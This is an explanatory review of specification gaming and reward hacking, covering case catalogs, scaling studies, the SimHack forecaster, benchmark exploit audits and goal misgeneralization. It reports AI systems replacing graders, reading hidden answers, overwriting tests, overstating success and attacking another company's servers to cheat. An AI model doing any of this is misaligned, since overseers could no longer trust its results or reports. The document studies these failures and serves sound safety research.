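*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such stories from digital evolution, a method that copies candidate designs, alters them at random and keeps the ones with the highest "fitness", a score that works like a reward. The organizers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32. Everyone behind a chosen story became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand. Only two of the paper's four categories, misspecified fitness functions and "unintended debugging", are mostly about failures. The others cover solutions that were better than anyone expected and solutions that resemble those found in nature.

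Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, maintains the other main catalog. She began it in 2018 by merging several existing lists, and since then anyone has been able to submit an entry through a form. She includes cases where a system satisfied the stated objective but not the intended one, and leaves out behavior that is merely surprising or clumsy. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports about 60 examples. A 2024 copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, and Krakovna put the number at more than 70 in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*.

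The two catalogs overlap a good deal, with 14 of the 62 entries in the 2024 copy citing Lehman and colleagues. The sources are also uneven. Many entries come from published papers, but one comes from a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner and another from a comment on a programmers' forum.

Deciding what belongs in a catalog of reward hacking takes judgment. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot that had to walk without its feet touching the ground. The researchers thought this was impossible, but the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, which they considered a legitimate solution. Krakovna and colleagues place AlphaGo's celebrated move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol on the same spectrum as cheating, and say there is no objective way to draw the line. Someone who predicts only that a system will do something its designers hadn't thought of has therefore not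 predicted whether it will be a failure or a success.

### What an engineer would have needed to know

For each of these ten entries, the last column gives the fact that would have made the exploit predictable.

| System | What the score measured | What it did | What an engineer needed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm stacking Lego | Height of the red block's bottom face | Turned the block upside down | The scoring rule |
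| Simulated creatures | Average speed over ten seconds | Grew tall and fell over | The scoring rule, and that bodies could be any height |
| Program that repairs a faulty sorter | Whether the output was in order | Made it return an empty list | That the test accepts an empty list |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Speed, minus bumper hits | Drove backwards | That it has no bumpers at the back |
| Networks learning which objects are edible | Eating food and avoiding poison | Ate every other item | That food and poison always alternated |
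| Aircraft braking system | Low mechanical stress | Applied an enormous force | That very large forces overflowed to zero |
| Robots in a video game | Getting past walls | Wiggled up and over them | A little-known bug in the game engine |
| Player of the arcade game Q*bert | Points | Made the platforms blink and points pour in | A bug in the game |
| Simulated robot hand | Human judgments of its grasp | Hovered between the camera and the object | What the judges could see |
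| Evolved electronic circuit | Telling two signals apart | Relied on disconnected parts | The physics of one particular chip |

These entries illustrate the range. Their proportions mean nothing, because another ten would divide differently.

The Lego block failure is among the easiest to predict. The quickest way to raise the bottom of a brick is to turn it over, and an engineer who looked for the simplest way to increase each term in the reward would probably have thought of it. Predicting the falling creatures also takes only a little physics. The vacuum cleaner and the edible objects are harder because the engineer has to suspect that an easily discovered fact matters, such as the robot having no bumpers at the back or the data alternating.

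The simulator could not store very large numbers, so they rolled over to zero, and it scored a crushing force as a perfectly gentle stop. The objective, "reduce the stress on the aircraft," does not suggest an arithmetic error. An engineer could have predicted from it that a good optimizer would use such a flaw if it found one, but she would have had to read the force calculation to learn where the flaw was.

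Simulators and graders are hand-written software, so these cases are failures of foresight from source code as well as from the objective, and having the code did not help much. Robert Feldt, who ran the aircraft experiment in 1997, expected the problem to take many generations to solve. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, and people suspected the simulator only after nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm. The Q*bert exploit raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug after decades of play.

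Krakovna and colleagues argue that when a system exploits a bug in its simulator, the underlying problem is an assumption the designer made without noticing, and that the same problem can arise in the real world. Someone who trains a system to manage traffic, for example, may assume without thinking about it that the road network's computers have no security holes.

Sometimes the objective has a bug. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a language model whose developers accidentally flipped the sign of its reward while reorganizing their code. The model learned to write obscene text in fluent English. To predict this, an engineer would have had to read the line of code that computed the reward, because the team's description of the reward would have led her to predict the opposite.

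Some graders also have scoring rules that are not written in code. In the Atari game Hero, a system learned to fire shots that barely missed a spider because the neural network that scored it, which had learned from human preferences, rewarded near misses. The network's designers could not have found that weakness by reading source code. The evolved circuit depended on the temperature of the laboratory and on electromagnetic coupling between parts of the chip not connected by wire, so predicting that it would fail on another chip required Dennett's physical stance.

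### What happened after the first exploit

Some of the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected also describe what happened after the researchers were first surprised. These stories are better evidence about foresight than the rest, because by then the researchers knew that the search would exploit any gap they left.

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored each on the greatest height its center of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started out lowest, which a tower can't raise by standing still. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better than before. These creatures had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and as they toppled head first, the foot of the pole swung up into the air.

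William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model had not ruled out. After they patched the model, the search broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The survivors evolved to stop copying themselves when given the test inputs. When he randomized the inputs, the organisms began to perform speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test. His next fix, which compared organisms with their ancestors as they ran, worked.

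In all these cases, anyone who predicted after the first exploit that the system would find another would have been right, but the researchers who rewrote the rules did not foresee which one. Other repairs worked the first time. Shuffling the order of the food and poison ended that exploit, and letting the creatures settle before the clock started ended the falling. Nobody has counted the repairs that worked, so we can't tell from these stories how often a second exploit follows the first.

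### Why the catalogs are weak evidence

The 2018 collection consists of stories that surprised someone. If an engineer notices before a run that her score rewards falling over, she changes the score and has no story to submit. A catalog of surprises will therefore be full of failures that nobody foresaw, no matter how good engineers are at foreseeing them, so it can't show that foresight is rare.

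Failures in a catalog can look predictable in hindsight even if they were hard to foresee. Lehman and colleagues warn against this bias and ask readers to give the original experimenters some leeway. Before the aircraft experiment, an overflow in the braking force was one of hundreds of things that might have gone wrong.

The catalogs also don't include the total number of tasks the AI systems carried out, so they can't show how often reward hacking happens. This is true even of the 2026 post *Your AIs don't do what you want*, which reports more than three thousand examples of reward hacking by AI systems in everyday use.

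Some experiments do measure how often reward hacking occurs when it is possible. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI trained language models on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 new types. When prompted to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited the tasks in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. A forecaster who assumed that these models would use every loophole would have been wrong most of the time, even though the models had been trained on exploits.

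*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) offers a way to collect such figures on a larger scale. The benchmark gives AI agents programming problems in a setting where cheating is easy, for instance by editing the test files or writing the expected answers into the program. It uses hidden tests, a check for edited files and a language model judge to detect cheating. Because the researchers left the loopholes open on purpose, the benchmark can measure how readily a model cheats but not how often ordinary projects contain loopholes.

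### Language models: new tricks or old ones?

Reports on language models since 2025 often include counts of reward hacking. METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in 2025. Most of the report's examples involve OpenAI's o3. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that searched the computer's memory for the answer the grader had already computed and returned it. It also disabled the mechanism the grader used to time the program. On another task, o3 replaced the grader with a version that always reported success.

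In METR's general set of software tasks, o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs. In its set of AI research tasks, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, and on one task o3 eventually did it in every run. METR thinks this may be because the research tasks let the model read the entire scoring function. That would help a forecaster, who can check before a run whether the model will be able to see its grader. But the research tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the visible grader may not explain the difference.

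These counts include only the cases METR caught. When METR compared its two detection methods on runs by an older model, both caught the same two cases, but each also missed cases the other caught, two for one method and one for the other. Even a complete search would leave some cases open to dispute. In one task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that did not exist, and METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it might not be cheating. Krakovna told AI Impacts that telling gaming from a lack of ability in language models takes judgment.

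Anthropic reported further cases in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, calls two of them novel. In one, the model had to speed up some training code and moved the work into a function that ran outside the timed section. In the other, it found the data that the grader would use to test its forecasts and trained on that data.

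The details may be new, but the tricks have close relatives in the older catalogs.

| Language model | Earlier system |
|---|---|
| o3 replaced its grader with one that always reported success | A program-repair system deleted the files of correct answers, after which its grader gave full marks |
| o3 looked up the answer that the grader had computed | An image classifier worked out labels from where the pictures sat on the hard drive |
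| Mythos Preview moved its work outside the timed section | The program-repair system wrote programs that slept forever, because sleep did not count toward the limit on processor time |

A reader of the 2018 catalogs could have predicted that in all these cases some runs would tamper with the answers, the clock or the grader if the model could access them, but not which function Mythos Preview would use.

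A case from 2026 shows how little the objective may reveal about the details of a failure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced this to a grader that was meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality but happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. This is the same sort of flaw as the near misses in Hero. An engineer could have guessed that the model would exaggerate whatever the grader rewarded, but would have been unlikely to predict goblins from the word "nerdy".

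Two things do seem new. The boat in CoastRunners had no concept of a race, whereas o3 could tell that it was cheating. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. Adding "please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked for the methods the task's designer intended, though with 20 runs per prompt that increase could be chance. Someone predicting o3's behavior from its instructions would have done badly, and would have done better using the kind of training it had been through, although METR's tests gave o3 no reward, so the behavior had to carry over from training.

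The other change is that systems can reach further. An engineer looking for loopholes in CoastRunners only had to examine the game. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test. Systems had gone after test answers before, but to predict how these models would do it, an engineer would have had to treat another company's computers as part of the test environment and know where their defenses were weak.

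Cheating also happens outside tests. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. Other work found that training in which models learn to reward hack can also make them more deceptive.

Even with counts, it is hard to predict the rate of reward hacking in one setting from the rate in another. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark, and the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. These figures describe different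 models on different tasks, and neither would have been a good estimate of the other.

There is also no clear trend that a forecaster could extend to the next model. One of the studies Rogero reviewed found less reward hacking in more capable models, while two others found more, each with an exception for one company's models. *Section 4a*, from the same online summary of Anthropic's system card, gives figures for coding problems that have no honest solution. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and the less capable Opus 4.6 cheated on 45%. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

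## Can reward hacking be forecast before training begins?

Catalogs of reward hacking rarely record what people expected alongside what the systems did. To test how predictable hacking is, researchers have deliberately written flawed objectives, trained systems on them, and measured how the outcome depends on factors known before training, such as the size of the network. Two studies from 2022 began this work and came to different conclusions about whether the damage appears gradually.

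### A sudden turn on the highway

The nine flawed rewards that Skalse and colleagues cited come from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They cover four simulators: traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on each flawed reward and also measured the true reward. In the five cases of reward hacking, larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of these, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues called a phase transition.

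In one traffic case, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. The policy controlled cars trying to join a highway from a ramp. Small networks merged the cars, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks kept the cars stopped on the ramp.

An engineer could work out from the objective, average speed, why a policy would park the merging car. Suppose, with invented figures, that N cars drive at 30 meters per second and that one merging car slows everybody, itself included, to 27. If it stays parked, the average speed of all N + 1 cars is 30N / (N + 1), which is more than 27 whenever N is greater than 9. On a busy highway, then, parking the car is the best policy under this objective. But the engineer couldn't calculate from this how large a network has to be before it finds the policy, and smaller networks showed little sign of it. Pan and colleagues concluded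 that extrapolating trends is not enough to catch every case of reward hacking.

She would also have raised false alarms if she had flagged all nine objectives. Four of them measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these made larger networks do worse. The other five replaced one of the right things, left one out or measured it in only some places, and four of them did harm. Nine cases are too few to show that this difference holds generally. One of the objectives that seemed harmless, in Riverraid, lowered the true reward when training went on for longer.

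### A curve for declining quality

The decline was much smoother in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper studied reward models, networks that learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human comparisons are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, optimized a language model against a proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

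They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The average gold score followed a different formula for each:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original model. The distance d measures how far optimization has moved the model's answers from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. Both have to be measured experimentally.

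For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so an engineer can calculate d, its square root, before generating any answers. Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25. For n = 1,000 answers, the KL divergence is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 and d is 2.43. The gain is then 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43), or about 0.95.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
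| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, or about 147 answers. Searching through more answers than that finds ones that the proxy scores higher and the gold model scores lower.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, before running the experiment with 60,000. The formula also fit the new results, and they describe this as a true advance prediction. Its coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so they could estimate the best attainable score for different proxy sizes.

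The formula predicts an average, and results on a single question can differ from it in ways that α and β don't predict. For example, a model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, the top answer was about a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge.

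Later work has extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) took the amount of preference data into account and found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developers allow. Raising M from 30,000 to 300,000 therefore increases the attainable gain by only about 11%, and K should rise by about 2.3 to use the extra data. Raising K much further risks making the answers worse.

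The smooth curves and the sudden turns are probably compatible. A reward model makes many small errors, which average out over many questions, whereas the traffic policy could greatly increase its reward with a single trick that it either used or didn't. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might break down once models were capable enough to manipulate the proxy actively. Coding models that replace their graders do something very similar, so forecasting when they will start requires a different method.

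### How SimHack simulates a training run

Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a tool for forecasting when cheating will take over, by training language models to solve programming problems. They gave half a point for code that compiled and three more points for passing the tests. They left one of two loopholes open. In the "overwrite" setting, they told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution but didn't show the function, so the model could write its own version that its solution would pass. In the "lazy" setting, a program could earn full marks by passing only the examples printed in the prompt, so the model could memorize their answers.

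A training recipe consists of the starting model, the problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. SimHack predicts a distribution of onset times for each recipe. Onset is the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks.

The simulator leaves out the network's weights. For each problem it stores a behavioral state, which is just three probabilities: that the next attempt will be correct, a hack, or something else. To get the starting values for the overwrite setting, the researchers sampled 1,024 attempts at every problem before training. A simulated step then works like this:

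1. Take the problems that the recipe schedules for this step.
2. Draw the set number of attempts at each one, using its three probabilities.
3. Compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem.
4. Update the probabilities for every problem, including those outside this batch.

In simplified form, the update is

S(t+1) ∝ a(B) · S(t) + b(B).

S(t) is the current state and B is the batch of attempts just drawn. The factor a strengthens or weakens a problem's existing tendencies, and b adds new ones, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The symbol ∝ means the simulator rescales the results so the three probabilities add up to 1. The working version makes the same kind of update to log-odds, the logarithms of the ratios between the probabilities, and smooths it over time.

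An invented example shows why hacking can spread. On one problem, the model starts with a 10% chance of a correct answer, a 5% chance of a hack and an 85% chance of something else. Sixteen attempts produce two correct answers, one hack and 13 failures that compile. The correct answers and the hack each earn 3.5 points, and the failures each earn 0.5. The average is 1.06, so the hack and the correct answers are all 2.08 standard deviations above it, and training reinforces the hack as strongly as each correct answer. Suppose that the whole batch, including hacks on other problems, raises the log-odds of a hack relative to failure by 0.5 and those of a correct answer by 0.2. The chance of a hack then rises from 5% to 7.8%, and the chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 11.6%. If many later steps have similar effects, hacks will become more common than correct answers.

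The researchers obtain a and b from reference runs, which are complete training runs that are smaller or use less compute. They fit the simulator by maximizing the probability it assigns to what the models did at each step. The 992 problems form nearly a million pairs in which one problem might influence the other, too many to learn separately from a few runs. SimHack therefore gives each problem a short list of numbers that describe how strongly it affects other problems and how strongly it responds to them.

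### How good are the forecasts?

The full dataset contains 325 runs of 33 recipes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. For the narrower main test, the team fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, all with one recipe and the overwrite loophole. It then predicted onset for eight recipes with the larger model, simulating each recipe 100 times. For the baseline, the team trained each recipe five times. It scored both methods against five further runs.

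| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss when predicting early onsets | 7.9% | 8.3% |

The simulation did better than the five real runs because onset depends heavily on chance. The median of five runs can easily differ from the median of the next five, and a hundred simulated runs average out more of that variation.

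In the table, both methods have an error of exactly zero for one recipe with a low learning rate, probably because hacking never reached half of all attempts, in which case the scoring rule records the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. A cautious engineer may care less about the median than about the step by which a fifth of runs have gone bad. SimHack was hardly better than five real runs at predicting that step, as the last row shows.

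How much compute the simulation saves depends on how many recipes a researcher wants to compare. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, roughly as much as three runs of the larger model at about 49 GPU-hours each. After that, each new simulation takes almost no compute.

Deng and colleagues used this to choose the order of the training problems. They designed several orders, picked four that looked promising in the simulator, and only then trained on them. The real runs confirmed the prediction, as hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders.

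### Why the starting rate does not settle the matter

A simpler forecast, based on how often each model hacks before training, can be wrong about which models reach onset first. Deng and colleagues found that one model that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach onset than another that rarely did. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem also changed when the same starting model reached onset. Putting easy problems first made onset earlier, perhaps because the hard problems were then grouped at the end, where few correct answers could compete with the hacks. More attempts per problem also tended to make onset earlier, since a rare hack had more chances to occur and be rewarded.

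They cite Jessica Li for the view that a behavior's initial frequency helps forecast reward hacking. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Li trained a one-billion-parameter language model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. The table shows how long each word took to appear in half of the stories.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Training steps to reach 50% |
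|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The order matches the simple forecast exactly. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100, so Li concluded that rare hacks take longer to develop but are still a risk. The figures for the rarest words are rough. All six percentages are multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared only once in the sample.

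Li's other experiments agree with SimHack. Li kept the secret word "silver" and the written instructions the same but changed how the official part of the task was scored. The word took 38 steps to reach 50% when the model had to satisfy every instruction to earn any credit, and 77 steps when it earned partial credit for seven of them. Li's explanation is that hacking grows fastest when the model has nothing more to gain from the official task, because the task is either already solved or out of reach. In another run, Li banned words containing the letter "v", which should have discouraged "silver", but the ban also made the official task harder, and the model adopted the word more readily.

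The starting rate therefore predicts onset fairly well when everything else is equal, as it was in the forest stories. When training recipes differ, an engineer also has to know how quickly honest work will improve, which is easy to misjudge. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit to study how reward hacking emerges, but had more trouble than expected getting reinforcement learning to produce it. The team suspects that hacking learned on one coding problem tends not to transfer to others in Qwen 3 models, the family SimHack was tested on.

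### What the forecast takes for granted

SimHack can predict a hack only if someone has identified the loophole in advance. The researchers planted both loopholes and wrote rules to recognize attempts that used them, and the simulator can predict only the behaviors those rules label. If the larger model had cheated in a third way, SimHack could not have predicted it. SimHack forecasts when hacking will start and what share of attempts will be hacks, though the paper gives error figures only for the timing.

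Forecasting also needs a working detector. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, point out that the monitors developers use make systematic errors. Such errors would distort both the reference runs and the forecast. The reference runs must also use the same pool of problems, so an engineer with an entirely new environment has to do some training before she can make a forecast. The researchers fitted the two loopholes separately and did not test whether runs with one could predict onset with the other.

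A weaker alternative is to look for warning signs during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studies what models learn before hacking becomes visible, including an ability to predict what the proxy will accept. Such a sign might let developers stop a run early, but it comes too late to help them choose the training recipe.

### Looking for loopholes in advance

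Several teams have asked language models to attack training tasks and benchmarks to find out, before training, what kind of failure to expect. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three leading models try to cheat on 1,860 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. A model judged the results, with human checks. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) audited coding tasks, most of which ask for a repair to real software. For the 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set, Rajan ran each successful attack beside the correct repair to confirm that the two behaved differently.

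| Tasks | Attack | Tasks with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,860 command-line tasks | Three leading models | 409 (22%) |
| Terminal Bench 2.0, part of the same audit | Three leading models | 47 of 89 (53%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, same tasks | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58%, average of three runs |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | One-shot attacks | 23 of 100 |
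| DeepSWE | One-shot attacks | 9 of 112 (8%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Agents acting as attackers | 0 of 61 |

A stronger attacker found more than twice as many exploits as a weaker one on the same 49 tasks. If an attacker finds no exploits, the tasks may therefore still contain some, and the model that eventually trains on those tasks may be better at finding exploits than the attacker was. Exploits can also remain after repairs. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro had already repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks when Rajan found exploits in 23 of the 100 he sampled.

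Audits also raise false alarms. When Rajan stopped showing Sonnet 5.5 part of the correct repair, 31% of the "exploits" that passed the tests were the correct repair. An auditor who didn't compare the two would have reported these honest solutions as cheating.

Models cheated successfully much more often when they could see the grader's source code. Zeng and colleagues found that, on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 69.9% of attempts without the code and 99.3% with it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 23.2% and 83.3%. The researchers then had a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, repeatedly attack the graders and fix the flaws it found. Opus 5's success rate fell to 12.1% without the code, but only to 63.1% with it. The people who wrote the aircraft simulator also had its code and missed the overflow, but they were not looking for ways to cheat.

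An audit can identify a kind of failure and an input that triggers it, usually as a working exploit, but it does not show whether a model in training will find the exploit. Rajan has some evidence from data that developers had used to train coding models, which included only solutions that passed the tests. Of 873 such solutions that differed from the correct repair, a reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong. In a second dataset the figure was 5.4%. One program detected the random numbers the test used and returned answers from a prepared table. These tasks were different from the 49 in the audit, and no person checked the labels, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often loopholes lead to wrong answers that training rewards.

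### Planting loopholes to measure the habit

Another approach is to plant a loophole and see which models use it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added a mock file system to a collection of text games. In some games, the file system contained either a hidden file with the solution or source code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, a player could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. The environment automatically records any use of these loopholes, so nobody has to judge whether a model cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies a similar method to command-line tasks.

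The average hack rate for 12 models was 17.2%, but it varied greatly with the loophole. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of trials and tampered with what the opponent saw in 5.7%. OpenAI's o3 opened the hidden solution in 29.1% and never accessed its opponent's instructions. A model's record with one loophole was therefore a poor guide to what it would do with another. Difficulty was a better guide, since most models hacked more as the games became harder. That fits Li's finding about tasks beyond a model's ability, although these models were playing the games, not training on them.

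### When loopholes outpace repairs

Deng and colleagues justify forecasting partly by citing Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (published August 31, 2026). Anthropic wrote that in spring 2026, reward hacks and misconfigurations "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". The company was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to rule on each one that the automated review flagged.

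In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs. The review had missed some flawed environments. In other cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

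Some failures became apparent only during training. In February, Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. An engineer could have guessed from the objective that a model would overdo whatever looked honest to a grader. The notes, which the model learned to write in environments that mentioned a reviewer and then wrote in others, would have been harder to predict. In a later account of its models' behavior in security tests, Anthropic said that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

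This may be one of the largest attempts yet to find reward hacks before they happen, but the company has not said how many of the flagged environments led a model to cheat, or how many of the unflagged ones did. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot calculate its hits and false alarms.

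## When does the objective mislead about what was learned?

Even if a company fixed every loophole in its training environments, so that only honest work earned a high score, an engineer could not tell from the objective alone how the finished system would behave. Training scores a policy only in the situations that come up during training, and policies that behave the same in those situations can behave differently in others.

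### Policies that tie

The objective can leave much of a policy's behavior undetermined. Suppose a policy is a table giving one of four moves for each of 30 situations. Training covers 20 of the situations, and each has one best move. The other ten entries can be anything, so 4^10 policies, or 1,048,576, share the top score. Training for longer on the same 20 situations does not reduce this number, but each new situation added to training divides it by four.

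A neural network tends to fill in the missing entries by treating similar situations alike, which is why trained systems can work on new inputs. Such tendencies, called inductive biases, aren't part of the objective, but they largely determine which of the tied policies training produces.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen, so a program can generate as many different levels as researchers need. In every level, the character starts on the far left and the coin is on the far right.

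In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game. The agents received a reward of 10 points for touching the coin, which ended the level, and no reward for anything else. Once the agents could reach the coin reliably, the researchers moved it to random reachable places and ran the agents without further training. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

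This is goal misgeneralization, because the agents kept their skills but used them to go to the wrong place. If their skills had failed to carry over, they would have died or got stuck.

The policies "reach the coin" and "go right" both earned 10 points on every training level, so nobody could have told from the rewards which one an agent had learned. The reward function correctly rewarded only reaching the coin, so an engineer who read nothing else would have predicted that the agent would look for the coin. If she had also read the 2018 description of the levels, she could have noticed that the coin was always in the same place and suspected that the agent might learn to go right instead.

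Matthew Barnett in 2019 and Evan Hubinger in 2020 made predictions of this type by reasoning about what an environment would fail to distinguish. Langosco and colleagues based two of their other tests on these proposals, and the agents failed as predicted. But researchers who set out to demonstrate a failure choose environments where they expect one, so these successes don't show how often the same reasoning would predict failures that don't occur.

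The raw score on the moved coins can also hide the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, and the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent running right will often bump into a coin on its way. The trained agent ran straight past coins that it missed, and its small advantage over the baseline could come entirely from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

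### Which wrong goal?

An engineer who knows the environment can see that two goals would earn the same reward in training, but she also needs to know which one the agent will learn. In one of the mazes that Langosco and colleagues built, the agent learned to go to a yellow diagonal line. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. An engineer could have listed color and shape as the two candidates before the test, but neither the reward nor the maze gave her grounds for predicting color.

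The list of candidates may also be incomplete. "Go right" fits what the CoinRun agents did, but so does "go to the wall", because each level ended at a wall. The researchers made the wall permeable to find out which the agents were doing. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

The training method also used a critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides changes to the policy. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, whether or not a coin was there. So the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, although they were trained together on the same reward.

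Barnett proposed a maze with keys and chests, where the agent earned reward only for opening chests and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Occasionally it also tried to reach the key icons in the on-screen display of its inventory. An engineer could have predicted the hoarding from the shortage of keys in training, but probably not the attempts to collect part of the display.

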